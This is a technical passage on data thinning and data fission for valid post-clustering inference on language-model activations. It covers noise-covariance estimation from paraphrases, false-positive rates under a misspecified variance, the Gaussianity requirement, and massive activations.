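Dharamshi and colleagues proved that no other recipe can avoid the need to know Σ. Their theorem concerns a single Gaussian vector x with at least two coordinates, whose covariance could be any covariance matrix. No procedure that works without knowing Σ can divide x into independent parts that all depend on the unknown parameters. (Without that last condition, we could call x one part and a coin toss the other.) The proof has four steps:

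1. Suppose the analyst knows the mean and subtracts it. If a split is impossible with this help, it is also impossible without it.
2. All the information in x about Σ is in the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of coordinates. An independent split of x would therefore also provide one of xxᵀ.
3. This matrix follows a Wishart distribution with one degree of freedom. For that family, the only way to recover the matrix from independent parts is to compute a matrix from each part and add them up.
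4. A result that goes back to the mathematician Paul Lévy in 1948 shows that xxᵀ is not the sum of independent random matrices.

A rough argument makes the last step plausible. Every row of xxᵀ is a multiple of x, so the matrix has a single direction. If two matrices of this kind add up to xxᵀ, both must have that same direction. But the direction is random, so two matrices that always share it can't be independent. A single number has no such direction, which is why Dharamshi and colleagues could thin the squared changes in wind speed when they knew the mean.

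The theorem still allows an analyst to split a table by rows or to mix rows that share a covariance, but neither method can test a particular row's label.

### Splitting a row into dependent parts

If independent parts are out of reach, the analyst can use data fission and accept dependent ones. The recipe is the same as for thinning, except that the analyst draws the added noise from N(0, Σ′), where Σ′ is any convenient covariance matrix. The two parts still add up to x, and their covariance is

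Cov(X⁽¹⁾, X⁽²⁾) = ε(1 − ε)(Σ − Σ′)

The test must then use the distribution of X⁽²⁾ given X⁽¹⁾. This is also Gaussian, and with ε = 0.5 its mean is

μ/2 + (Σ − Σ′)(Σ + Σ′)⁻¹(X⁽¹⁾ − μ/2)

For example, if one coordinate has noise variance 4 and the analyst adds noise of variance 1, the factor in the middle is 3/5. When the training part is 1 above its mean, we should expect the test part to be 0.6 above its own mean even if there is no real structure, so only a larger excess would be evidence of structure.

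Dharamshi and colleagues checked the method on 1,000 simulated tables with 25 unrelated rows and 100 columns, in which neighbouring columns were strongly correlated. In each table they picked the two rows that looked most closely related in the training part and tested that relationship. Using the full table both to pick the pair and to test it produced too many false positives, and so did treating the two parts as independent. Only the test based on the conditional distribution kept the false positive rate at its nominal level.

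They also clustered 64 electrodes using the training part of a one-second brain recording. They chose five clusters because that number best predicted the test part given the training part. They could do this without knowing Σ because they assumed a mean of zero and a simple form for the covariance. One matrix described how the electrodes were related, and a single parameter described how quickly the signal changed over time.

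No such help is available when every row of the activation matrix has its own mean. The conditional distribution depends on both μ and Σ, and splitting adds no information about either, so an analyst who split the row without using Σ still needs it for the test. Fission is therefore useful for activations only if the analyst can justify a simple model of the means and the noise.

Dependence also reduces precision. The amount of information in each part depends on the unknown Σ, so the analyst can't set that amount exactly. In their commentary on fission, Neufeld and colleagues give an extreme example with Poisson counts, where the training part is sometimes zero and the test part then contains no information. Confidence intervals from that split have infinite width on average, whereas thinning the same counts gives intervals with finite average width.

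### Where a noise covariance could come from

Some fields have a noise level before the analysis begins. Kawano and colleagues could thin survey estimates because the design of a survey determines how much each estimate would vary between samples. Interpretability researchers have to measure the noise, and the most direct way is to collect replicates. If each of n items has r replicates xᵢ₁, …, xᵢᵣ with average x̄ᵢ, the pooled estimate is

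S = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)ᵀ / (n(r − 1))

Subtracting each item's average removes the differences between items, so S estimates only the noise. This estimate assumes that all items have the same Σ, which may be wrong if some prompts are more sensitive to wording than others.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An analyst with 500 items and 10 paraphrases of each has 500 × 9 = 4,500 degrees of freedom, barely more than the number of coordinates. If the true noise had variance 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of S would run from about 0.002 to 3.8, according to random matrix theory. The analyst would then add almost no noise in some directions and noise with nearly four times the correct variance in others. To keep every eigenvalue within about 20% of its true value, the analyst would need roughly 820 paraphrases of each item.

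The estimate is much more accurate for a few directions fixed in advance. With 4,500 degrees of freedom, the standard error of the variance along one such direction is about 2% of its value. An analyst could use a separate dataset to choose 50 directions, reduce every row to its coordinates along them, and estimate a 50 × 50 matrix. Its eigenvalues would be within about 20% of the true values, but the analyst would lose any structure outside those directions.

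Two papers on how models represent meaning already collect the kind of data such an estimate needs. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, subtract the activation of a prompt from those of its paraphrases and compute a covariance from the differences. They do the same for edits that change the meaning, then look for directions with a high ratio of variance from these edits to variance from paraphrases. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, use similar pairs to train directions that respond to meaning but not wording.

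Dasgupta and colleagues' matrices would need adjusting before they could serve as Σ. If the original prompt is itself a typical wording, each difference contains the noise of two wordings, so its covariance is 2Σ. There are also far fewer paraphrases than dimensions, which leaves most directions with an estimated variance of zero. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the variance in every direction to make their equations solvable. In thinning, that constant would be the assumed noise variance in every direction the paraphrases did not cover, and the analyst would have no evidence for its value.

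A larger dataset from the same model could supply Σ instead. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations from eight models for 5,000 nouns, each in 50 natural sentences. Pooling the variation within words would give 245,000 degrees of freedom per model, enough to estimate the eigenvalues of a 4,096-dimensional covariance to within about 30%. But that noise would come from placing a word in different sentences, and it may be very different from the noise from rewording a request. A Σ estimated from another dataset should come from the same layer and token position, similar prompts and the same source of variation.

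The remaining option is a simpler model of Σ. A diagonal matrix has only 4,096 entries to estimate, but it assumes that the noise in different coordinates is uncorrelated, and even small correlations can make it badly wrong. If 100 coordinates each have noise variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the noise variance along the direction that weights them equally is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, while the diagonal model gives 1. PCA finds directions of large variance, so it would tend to pick the direction where the diagonal model underestimates the noise.

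Khatri found that rounding noise tends to be largest along the principal components where the activations vary most, so equal noise in every direction would be a poor model even for rounding noise. Modeling the noise covariance as a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal one can allow for a few strong shared directions. With 20 such directions, the model has about 86,000 parameters, and the analyst still needs replicates to estimate them.

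### If there are replicates, split them

An analyst who has replicates for every item may not need thinning. With ten paraphrases of each prompt, the analyst can average the activations from five to make the training part and from the other five to make the test part. If the paraphrases are independent draws from the possible wordings, the two averages have independent noise. The noise does not have to be Gaussian, and the analyst can make the split without knowing Σ.

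Splitting the paraphrases into two groups also loses no information compared with thinning their average. The average of all ten paraphrases has noise covariance Σ/10. Thinning it with ε = 0.5 and rescaling gives two parts, each with noise covariance Σ/5, the same as an average of five paraphrases. Putting eight paraphrases in the training part and two in the test part corresponds to ε = 0.8. Thinning allows finer choices of ε, but this matters only when there are very few replicates.

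The cluster test works as before, with the two sets of averages in place of the thinned parts. Its standard error requires only the variance of the noise along the line between the two training centres. The analyst can estimate this variance from the spread of each item's five test paraphrases around their average. With 500 items, the estimate has 2,000 degrees of freedom. The p-value will be accurate if the clusters are large enough for the gap between their averages to be close to Gaussian.

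The choice of replicates determines what counts as noise. If every paraphrase of a prompt keeps the same unusual word, the effect of that word is part of the row mean, and a cluster based on it will pass the test. If the researcher writes ten templates and fills each with all 500 items, the sensible split puts each template entirely in the training part or the test part. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, because PCA directions could have reflected the style of the prompts rather than the intended concepts. Directions for the same concept from different templates were much more similar than directions for different concepts from the same templates.

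Thinning is therefore most useful when the analyst can estimate Σ from other data but can't repeat the items. For instance, a research group might have one stored vector for each of several thousand conversations with a model that its developer has since withdrawn. If the group also stored activations for a few hundred prompts, each in many wordings, it could estimate Σ from those and thin the conversations. The result would depend on whether the noise is similar in both sets.

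A vocabulary's embeddings are a harder case because they have no wording or sampled text to vary. The obvious way to repeat them is to train the model again from a different random start, but the new model's coordinates would not line up with the old ones, so the second set of embeddings would not directly provide a Σ for the first.

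## What happens when the noise covariance is wrong or the clusters are real?

An analyst who estimates the noise covariance from paraphrases, or borrows it from another dataset, will get it partly wrong. Let Σ be the true covariance and Σ̃ the one that the analyst uses. The noise already in x gives the parts a covariance of ε(1 − ε)Σ, but the added noise now subtracts ε(1 − ε)Σ̃. As with data fission, this leaves

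Cov(X⁽¹⁾, X⁽²⁾) = ε(1 − ε)(Σ − Σ̃)

In their data thinning paper, Neufeld and colleagues proved this formula for single values, provided the assumed variance doesn't depend on the value being split. They also thinned 100,000 draws from a normal distribution with variance 5, using 50 different assumed variances, and the correlations between the parts followed the formula.

If Σ̃ is too small, the covariance between the training and test parts is positive. Noise that pushes a row into a cluster in the training part also pushes it the same way in the test part, which is a weaker form of double dipping. If Σ̃ is too large, the covariance is negative. A row that is high in the training part tends to be low in the test part, which can hide real structure.

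The covariance error along v, vᵀ(Σ − Σ̃)v, matters most for a test along a direction v. A covariance estimate can have the right total variance and still be badly wrong in the direction that k-means finds.

### How quickly false positives increase

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, worked out how an error in the variance affects a test between two clusters. They considered n values from a single Gaussian with variance σ², so there are no real groups. The analyst thins the values using an assumed variance σ̃², runs k-means with k = 2 on the training part, and compares the clusters with a t test on the test part. The derivation has three steps:

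1. K-means cuts the training part near its mean. The upper cluster averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, training standard deviations above the cut, and the lower cluster averages the same distance below it.
2. If the two parts have correlation ρ, a row that is one standard deviation high in the training part is, on average, ρ standard deviations high in the test part. The clusters therefore differ by 2ρ√(2/π) standard deviations in the test part.
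3. Dividing this gap by its standard error gives the average t statistic:

m = ρ√n / √(π/2 − ρ²)

For large n, t is close to normal with mean m and variance 1. The false positive rate at the 5% level is the chance that such a variable falls outside ±1.96.

Hivert and colleagues write the split in terms of τ. Substituting ε = 1/(1 + τ²) gives

ρ = √(ε(1 − ε)) (σ² − σ̃²) / √((εσ² + (1 − ε)σ̃²)((1 − ε)σ² + εσ̃²))

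With ε = 0.5, this simplifies to (σ² − σ̃²)/(σ² + σ̃²).

The formula agrees with the bell-curve example. If an analyst adds no noise, then σ̃² = 0 and ρ = 1, and the formula gives m = 18.7 for 200 rows. In that example, clustering and testing on the same 200 draws gave a t statistic of about 19.

Now suppose that the analyst's variance is 10% too low and ε = 0.5. The correlation is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, which seems negligible. But m is 0.042√n, so the false positive rate is 7% with 100 rows, 26% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. The formula gives these rates for a nominal 5% test:

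| Assumed variance | 100 rows | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows | 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 7% | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| 5% too low | 5% | 10% | 53% | 100% |
| 2% too low | 5% | 6% | 13% | 72% |
| 1% too low | 5% | 5% | 7% | 25% |

Hivert and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations with up to 1,000 rows. They suggest that a very small error in the variance may be acceptable, which is true for tables of that size. Activation datasets are often larger, and for the 25,000 sentences that Okcu and colleagues clustered, a variance 10% too low would make a false positive almost certain. An uneven split helps only a little, since raising ε to 0.8 lowers the false positive rate for 1,000 rows from 26% to 19%.

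The analyst can also use the formula to calculate how wrong the assumed variance would have to be to explain a result. With 200 rows and ε = 0.5, noise alone would give an average t of 5 only if the true variance were about 2.4 times the assumed variance. With 25,000 rows, an 8% difference would be enough. A large t statistic from a large table is therefore weak evidence unless the analyst knows the noise variance very accurately.

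Ten paraphrases of each of 500 prompts give an estimate of the noise covariance with 4,500 degrees of freedom. When the analyst uses it to thin 500 rows of activations, the false positive rate along a direction fixed in advance is about 5.4%, averaged over the possible errors in the estimate. Thinning 25,000 rows with the same estimate raises this average to about 24%. To keep the rate near 5%, the analyst needs several times as many degrees of freedom as rows.

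Too much added noise can also cause false positives, because a t test usually counts gaps in both directions. With 1,000 rows and a variance 10% too high, the false positive rate is about 23%. Most of these gaps are reversed, meaning that the cluster with the higher centre in the training part has the lower average in the test part. Real clusters tend to keep the same order in both parts, so a large reversed gap is a warning that Σ̃ may be too large. An analyst can avoid most of these errors by counting only gaps in the expected direction. When Σ̃ is too small, there is no such warning, because the false clusters look just like real ones.

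### Why the total covariance hides real clusters

The easiest covariance to compute from an activation matrix is the total covariance. If the row means have covariance B, the total covariance is B + Σ. Over all the rows, the covariance between the two parts is

ε(1 − ε)(B + Σ − Σ̃)

When Σ̃ equals Σ, the covariance between the two parts is ε(1 − ε)B, which comes only from real structure. It is zero when Σ̃ equals the total covariance. We can't tell from the two parts whether Σ̃ is right, because either real structure or too little added noise could make them agree more than expected.

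In the one-column table of 200 rows, the cluster means are −1 and 1, the noise variance is 1, and the total variance is 2. If the analyst thins with ε = 0.5 and the correct variance of 1, the expected gap between the clusters in the test part is about 0.52. If the analyst uses the total variance instead, the extra noise lowers the share of correct labels from 76% to 72%, which alone would reduce the gap to 0.44. The two parts are also negatively correlated within each cluster, which removes another 0.39 and leaves a gap of about 0.05. The expected z falls from about 5 to 0.3.

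Moving the groups further apart does not solve the problem, because it also increases the total variance. With means at −2 and 2, the expected z is about 17 with the correct variance but only about 1 with the total variance. A small gap remains in both examples because the rows come from two groups and don't follow a single Gaussian, so using the total variance makes the parts uncorrelated but not independent.

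Hivert and colleagues use this effect to argue against thinning for clusters. They assume a mixture model, in which each row belongs to one of several groups and group g has its own mean and noise covariance Σ_g. They compare two ways of splitting the rows. Marginal thinning ignores the groups and uses the total covariance for every row. Conditional thinning uses Σ_g for each row in group g. Within a group, the parts have these covariances:

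| Method | Covariance within group g | Covariance over all rows |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal thinning | ε(1 − ε)(Σ_g − total covariance) | 0 |
| Conditional thinning | 0 | ε(1 − ε) × covariance of the group means |

In 1,000 simulations of a Gaussian mixture with known parameters, k-means recovered the groups almost perfectly even with marginal thinning when the training part received most of the information. But the test part then kept so little of the difference between the groups that the t test often failed to detect it. Conditional thinning gave more accurate clusters and a more powerful test.

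In another simulation, k-means wrongly split one real group into two clusters. A t test between the two clusters should have found no difference, but marginal thinning gave too many false positives. Marginal thinning uses the total covariance, which includes the differences between groups and so is the wrong noise covariance for any single group. As a result, the two parts of the thinned data stay correlated within each group (first column of the table above). Conditional thinning kept the false positive rate at its nominal level.

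The result was similar for negative binomial counts. Hivert and colleagues generated 100 values from two groups, with means of 5 and 60 and different amounts of extra variation. They asked k-means for three clusters, so it had to split a real group. Tests comparing the two parts of that group gave evenly spread p-values only when they thinned each group with its own estimated parameter.

Conditional thinning did well in these simulations because the researchers knew which group each row belonged to. An analyst with real data would have to cluster the rows to find the groups, and would then need a valid test of those clusters, which is what thinning was supposed to provide. Hivert and colleagues therefore conclude that the method is circular. They also considered splitting the data into three parts and using one to estimate the covariance, but the analyst already needs the covariance to make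 that split.

### Thinning one coordinate at a time

Thinning each column separately with its own noise variance avoids estimating a large covariance matrix. This is Gaussian thinning with a diagonal Σ̃. Even if every variance is right, the covariance between one column of the training part and a different column of the test part is ε(1 − ε) times the noise covariance of those two columns. If the noise in columns 1 and 2 is correlated, column 1 of the training part is independent of column 1 of the test part but not of column 2 of the test part.

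Negative binomial thinning always splits each count on its own, so it ignores any correlation between variables. Hivert and colleagues tested the consequences on simulated tables of 100 rows and 50 variables. All the rows came from one population, and every pair of variables had the same correlation, between 0 and 0.9. With no correlation and the right parameters, the false positive rate was 5%. The rate rose with the correlation, even though the parameters were still right. Gaussian thinning with the full covariance matrix did not have this problem.

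They then analysed 454 granulocytes, a type of white blood cell, from one donor's bone marrow. They kept the 500 most variable genes and estimated each gene's extra variation from the same cells. After thinning each gene separately, they ran k-means with two clusters on the training part and used the test part to test every gene for a difference between the clusters. They found a difference in all 500 genes, so if the cells are all alike, the false positive rate was 1. When they clustered the cells separately for each gene, using only that gene's training counts, and tested the same gene, the rate was 0.05.

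Hivert and colleagues attribute the false positives to correlations between genes in the same regulatory networks. A cluster based on many genes in the training part can predict a gene in the test part through the other genes correlated with it. The gene-by-gene result supports this explanation, since the other genes play no part in forming a cluster based on one gene.

But neither rate is easy to interpret. The evidence that the cells contain no clusters is that they share a cell type and form no separate groups on two-dimensional maps. Cells of one type can still differ gradually, for instance in maturity. If their expected counts differ in this way, some of the "false" positives are correct, but they reflect a gradient rather than two kinds of cell.

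The rate of 0.05 may also look better than it is. The researchers estimated each gene's variation from all the cells together, so the estimate includes any real differences between cells. Thinning with that estimate makes the two parts of each gene's data nearly uncorrelated whether or not real differences exist. The same paper shows this in a dataset that combines granulocytes with a related cell type, CD24-positive neutrophils. Gene-by-gene clustering controlled false positives there too, but it missed real differences between the cell types unless the researchers estimated the variation separately for each type.

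Activations would have the same problem, because their coordinates are usually correlated. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows with equal means and 100 columns with noise variance 1, and every pair of columns has a correlation of only 0.1. The analyst thins each column separately with ε = 0.5 and the correct variance. The shared noise is the largest source of variation in the training part, so k-means splits the rows by it. Each column then has an expected t of about 5 in the test part, and more than 99% of the tests are false positives.

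Replacing the columns with principal components before thinning would not, in general, fix the leak between columns. PCA removes the correlations in the total covariance, but the noise in different components can still be correlated if the row means differ. Clustering one coordinate at a time would avoid the leak, but it could only find groups visible in a single coordinate. Testing clusters across many coordinates requires the full noise covariance for at least the directions used in the clustering.

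### Which part of the circularity argument survives?

The model in the original thinning papers allows for clusters, although Hivert and colleagues write that existing thinning methods assume a single population without them. Their description does fit marginal thinning. In their review, Neufeld and colleagues model clustering by giving every entry of the table its own fixed mean and all entries the same noise variance. They assume nothing about how the means arose, so there can be any number of groups. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, use a similar model with a full noise covariance matrix shared by all rows.

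If every group in a mixture has the same noise covariance Σ, conditional thinning adds noise with covariance Σ to every row, whatever its group. This is the same as ordinary Gaussian thinning, so the analyst needs to know Σ but not the group labels. This procedure gives the z of about 5 in the example with means at −1 and 1.

The circularity argument is therefore too broad, but it is correct when each row may have its own mean. In that case, the analyst can't estimate Σ from the table itself without knowing which rows share a mean.

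Other methods that need Σ have the same difficulty. Chen and Gao discuss tests that use the full data but correct for k-means having chosen the clusters. When real clusters exist, the total covariance overestimates the noise, so these tests lose power. They also review earlier work showing that the false positive rate can be controlled in large samples, but the proof requires an estimate of Σ from data independent of the clustered sample.

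Some authors have proposed thinning with an estimated variance and treating the parts as independent, arguing that the estimate becomes accurate in large samples. In their commentary on data fission, Neufeld and colleagues object that splitting single observations is most useful when there are few of them, which is also when the estimate is least reliable. Activation matrices usually have many rows, but without replicates the extra rows don't improve the estimate, and they make the test more sensitive to any error in Σ̃.

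Estimating the covariance from data outside the table, such as replicates or another dataset, avoids the circularity. For some statistical models, part of the same dataset is enough. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) estimates the covariance from a pilot group of subjects, then uses it to split the data for everyone, including the pilot group. The paper proves that the resulting dependence becomes negligible in large samples if the pilot estimate is accurate enough. This works because the growth-curve model separates variation between subjects from the remaining noise. A random subset of rows from an activation matrix would not separate them, but a subset of prompts with several paraphrases each could.

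Hivert and colleagues' point about unequal noise is harder to answer. Activations may vary more with wording for some kinds of prompt than for others, and a single Σ would then be wrong for both. Suppose two groups of 100 rows have the same mean in one column but noise variances of 0.5 and 1.5, and the analyst thins every row with the average, 1. If k-means splits only the noisier group down the middle, a nominal 5% test reports a difference between the halves 37% of the time. If it splits only the quieter group, the rate is 79%, and most of the reported differences have the opposite sign from the original split. If it splits both groups at the same point, the errors largely cancel and the rate is about 7%. A shared Σ is therefore most misleading when the clusters divide prompts that have the same kind of noise and that noise differs from the average.

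Hivert and colleagues consider giving each row its own mean and variance, and estimating the variance from nearby rows. This would include mixtures as a special case without requiring labels. But the analyst has to choose the neighbourhood's size. The variance estimate can be too high if a large neighbourhood includes rows from other groups, and too low if a small one contains only a few rows chosen for being close together. Hivert and colleagues acknowledge that the right size depends on the unknown groups and how far apart they are.

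Replicates are a better source of row-specific variances because the analyst doesn't need to know which rows are similar. Ten paraphrases of one prompt determine its noise variance along a given direction only to within about 47%, so estimating it separately for each prompt is impractical. But the analyst can use replicates to check whether a shared Σ is reasonable for the clusters in the training part. An analyst who can still run the model can collect ten paraphrases for each of 50 prompts per cluster and estimate the noise variance along v to within about 7% in each cluster. This would easily reveal a difference between variances of 0.5 and 1.5, but it isn't accurate enough to thin 10,000 rows, where even a 5% error makes more than half of the tests of a single group come out positive.

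## Are activations close enough to Gaussian?

Even if the noise covariance Σ is known exactly, the two parts are independent only if the noise is Gaussian. Using the correct Σ gives them zero covariance, but zero covariance implies independence only for jointly Gaussian variables. With any other noise, the parts still depend on each other.

### Why the noise has to be Gaussian

If two weighted sums of the same independent random variables are independent of each other, and no weight is zero, then all the variables are Gaussian. Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved this separately in 1953.

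In thinning, the variables are the noise e in a row and the noise w that the analyst adds. After subtracting their means, the two parts are

a = εe + √(ε(1 − ε)) w

b = (1 − ε)e − √(ε(1 − ε)) w

None of the four weights is zero, so a and b can be independent only if e is Gaussian. For vectors, the same argument applies along every direction. The theorem also requires w to be Gaussian, so if the activations have Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, adding Laplace noise instead of Gaussian noise can't make a and b independent.

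The remaining dependence shows up in the squares of the parts. Let the noise in one coordinate have variance σ² and fourth cumulant κ₄, which is the average of e⁴ minus 3σ⁴. Dividing κ₄ by σ⁴ gives the excess kurtosis. For two uncorrelated variables with mean zero, the covariance of the squares equals their joint fourth cumulant. Cumulants of independent terms add up, and Gaussian noise has a fourth cumulant of zero, so w contributes nothing. The noise e enters twice with weight ε and twice with weight 1 − ε, which gives

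Cov(a², b²) = ε²(1 − ε)² κ₄

With ε = 0.5 and excess kurtosis k, the correlation between the squares works out at k/(k + 8):

| Noise in one coordinate | Excess kurtosis | Correlation of squared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.18 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.27 |
| Exponential | 6 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 5% of rows, 0 in the rest | 15 | 0.65 |

For Laplace noise, a row that is far from its mean in the training part therefore tends to be far from it in the test part too. This happens because a Laplace value behaves like a Gaussian value whose variance changes from row to row. The analyst adds the same amount of noise to every row, which is too little for some rows and too much for others. These errors cancel in the covariance between the two parts, but the squared values in the two parts remain correlated.

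Skewed noise causes a more direct problem. The average of a²b is ε²(1 − ε)κ₃, where κ₃ is the average of e³. When κ₃ is positive, rows with extreme training values in either direction tend to have above-average test values.

K-means can turn this into a false cluster. Suppose every row mean is zero, the noise is exponential with variance 1 (shifted to have mean zero), and the analyst uses the correct variance, ε = 0.5 and three clusters. K-means puts about 37% of the rows in the lowest cluster, 47% in the middle one and 16% in the highest. All three should average zero in the test part, but they average about 0.15, −0.20 and 0.24. A test comparing the middle and highest clusters has an expected z of about 3 with 200 rows, 6.7 with 1,000 and 33 with 25,000. The gap also has the expected sign, so the analyst couldn't tell from the result that the difference is false.

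Symmetric heavy tails do less harm when there are only two clusters. With Laplace noise, k-means splits the training part at zero, and the gap in the test part averages about −0.11, opposite in sign to the training gap. Near the centre, a high training value is more likely to come from the added noise, which lowers the test value, while further out it is more likely to come from the row's own noise, which raises both. Rows with a training value above 1, about 7% of the table, average 0.11 above zero in the test part, while those between 0 and 1 average 0.08 below. False gaps with the same sign as the training gap therefore appear once k-means has enough clusters to separate the tails.

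These calculations apply to a row's projection onto v, the direction under test, which may be much closer to Gaussian than the row's individual coordinates. If v gives equal weight to 100 coordinates with independent Laplace noise, the excess kurtosis along v is only 0.03. Averaging over the rows of a cluster also makes the distribution of the gap more Gaussian, but leaves it centred in the wrong place.

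Real groups and non-Gaussian noise can also produce the same table. Suppose each value is the sum of a Gaussian number and an exponential one. The cluster of highest values is real if the exponential number is part of the row mean, because the rows then really differ, but false if that number is part of the noise. Likewise, a table with half of its row means at −1 and half at 1 could be a sample from one population whose noise has two humps. With one measurement per row, a significant test result may not distinguish groups from an unusual noise distribution.

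### Where activations look Gaussian

Most of the evidence on how activations are distributed comes from research on making language models more efficient. *Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) presents a method for shrinking the data about earlier tokens that a model stores while generating text. To decide what to delete, the method predicts the model's future queries, the vectors that its attention heads compare with earlier tokens. It models these queries as Gaussian, which gives a short formula for the expected attention to each stored token.

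Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors entering attention blocks and MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately) typically look roughly Gaussian, while those inside the blocks look more like a Laplace distribution. Devoto and colleagues plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The distributions of the vectors between blocks were single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, apart from a few outliers with heavy tails, and the queries looked clearly Gaussian.

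On this evidence, an analyst who plans to use Gaussian thinning should prefer the vectors between blocks to the values inside an MLP. But a histogram shows only one coordinate at a time, and it shows the centre of a distribution much better than its tails. The successful compression only weakly supports the Gaussian model, because the method only needs to rank tokens roughly correctly by importance, whereas a slight dependence can make a thinning test on a large table fail.

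*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), provides an indirect check of the tails. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. Some features never become active on any input, which is rare for some models and common for others. The researchers explain this difference using the ratio γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When γ is large, the average pushes many features permanently below zero before training starts.

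Simon and colleagues' formula for the share of dead features is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It assumes that activations are Gaussian along random directions, in which case the largest of 100,000 values lies about 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. Across 454 model-layer pairs from language, vision, protein and genomic models, the formula slightly overestimated the share for some layers. Simon and colleagues attribute this to tails heavier than a Gaussian's, because a few extreme values activate features that would be dead under the Gaussian assumption. A random direction combines all the coordinates, so the tails of single coordinates may be heavier still.

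A large γ does not by itself harm thinning, because a constant offset is part of every row's mean. But the study gives reason not to generalise from one layer to another. With the same autoencoder settings, the share of dead features in the protein model ESM3 ranged from more than 80% in early layers to less than 20% in later ones.

### Massive activations

Many language models have outlier activations far too large for any Gaussian. An activation is usually called massive if its size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes massive activations as a handful of coordinates at a single token position, usually the first, that hardly change from one text to another. Training determines which coordinates these are. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had none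 of their three largest coordinates in common.

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured the values largest in magnitude in several models, averaged over 100 samples of text. At the first token, one coordinate of Qwen2.5-7B averaged −9,057 and another −5,757. The largest in Llama-3.1-8B averaged about −300. Raman et al. distinguish these values from channel-wise outliers, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. These are easier to handle, because a coordinate with a large variance can still be Gaussian, and Σ can include that variance.

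Massive activations can dominate PCA. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded activations for the words in complete sentences and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, one component was enough, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 2,051. The largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the Llama model.

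One coordinate is enough to explain this. If it equals 8,000 in 1% of the rows and is near zero in the rest, its variance is about 630,000. The other 1,535 coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B would have a combined variance of only 1,535 if each had variance 1. A direction that explains 90% of the variance for this reason mainly separates a few special tokens from the rest, but a researcher might think it shows that the model compresses its information.

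The choice of tokens may also explain why Li and Subramani found nothing above 40 in a Llama model where Raman and colleagues found values near 300. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a start marker before the text. The massive activations would then be at the marker, which wouldn't appear in Li and Subramani's table because it isn't a word.

The attention mechanism has a large effect on these outliers. Most language models use a function called softmax to turn attention scores into weights that add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even if no token is relevant. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced it with a function that allows all the weights to be zero. They trained models of two sizes with each function, ran ten texts through them, and pooled the activations from all layers to compute the kurtosis:

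| Model size | Softmax | Softpick |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 33,510 | 340 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 74,456 | 2,193 |

Even the lowest of these figures is far from Gaussian. With an excess kurtosis of 340, the squares of the two thinned parts would have a correlation of 0.98. However, pooling can produce a high kurtosis even when every coordinate is Gaussian. For example, if 1% of the values come from Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 10 and the rest from Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1, the pool has an excess kurtosis of about 73. The comparison between the two functions is good evidence that softmax causes most of the extreme values, but the pooled figures don't measure how non-Gaussian any particular coordinate is.

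### The spread over tokens is not the noise in a row

All of these studies measured how activations vary across tokens, but thinning depends on how the noise varies around each row's own mean. These two distributions can have quite different shapes. If the row means form two distant groups, the distribution across tokens has two humps even when the noise is exactly Gaussian. It can also look Gaussian when the noise is skewed, if the row means form a smooth bell curve.

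Massive activations barely change with the text, so rewording a prompt should leave them almost the same. The very high kurtosis over tokens therefore doesn't show that the noise from rewording has heavy tails. In a table of first tokens, massive activations would be a nearly constant offset. In a table with tokens from every position, they would separate the first tokens into a real but uninteresting cluster, which would pass the test with a correct Σ.

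The roughly Gaussian shape between blocks also doesn't show that this noise is Gaussian, because rewording a prompt could still make its vector jump from one region to another.

An analyst with replicates can check the noise directly by subtracting each item's average and examining the remainders. With ten paraphrases of each of 500 prompts, the standard error of the excess kurtosis along a fixed direction is about 0.07 if the noise is close to Gaussian. This is small enough to detect an excess kurtosis of 0.3, which would give the squared parts a correlation of only 0.04 at ε = 0.5. Subtracting the average makes the noise look more Gaussian than it is, especially with few paraphrases. The remainders have about 81% of the true excess kurtosis with ten paraphrases and half of it with two, and with two any skew disappears.

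### What one huge value does to thinning

A single massive activation can spoil the split for all the other rows if the analyst estimates the noise from the table. Suppose a column has one value of 8,000 and 999 values that are noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The column's estimated standard deviation is about 253, almost entirely because of the large value. With ε = 0.5, the analyst adds noise with a standard deviation of about 126.

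For an ordinary row, the training part is half of a number near 1 plus noise of around 126, which hides any structure among these rows. If the rows formed two groups with means at −2 and 2, a cut at zero in the training part would put only 50.3% of them in the right group.

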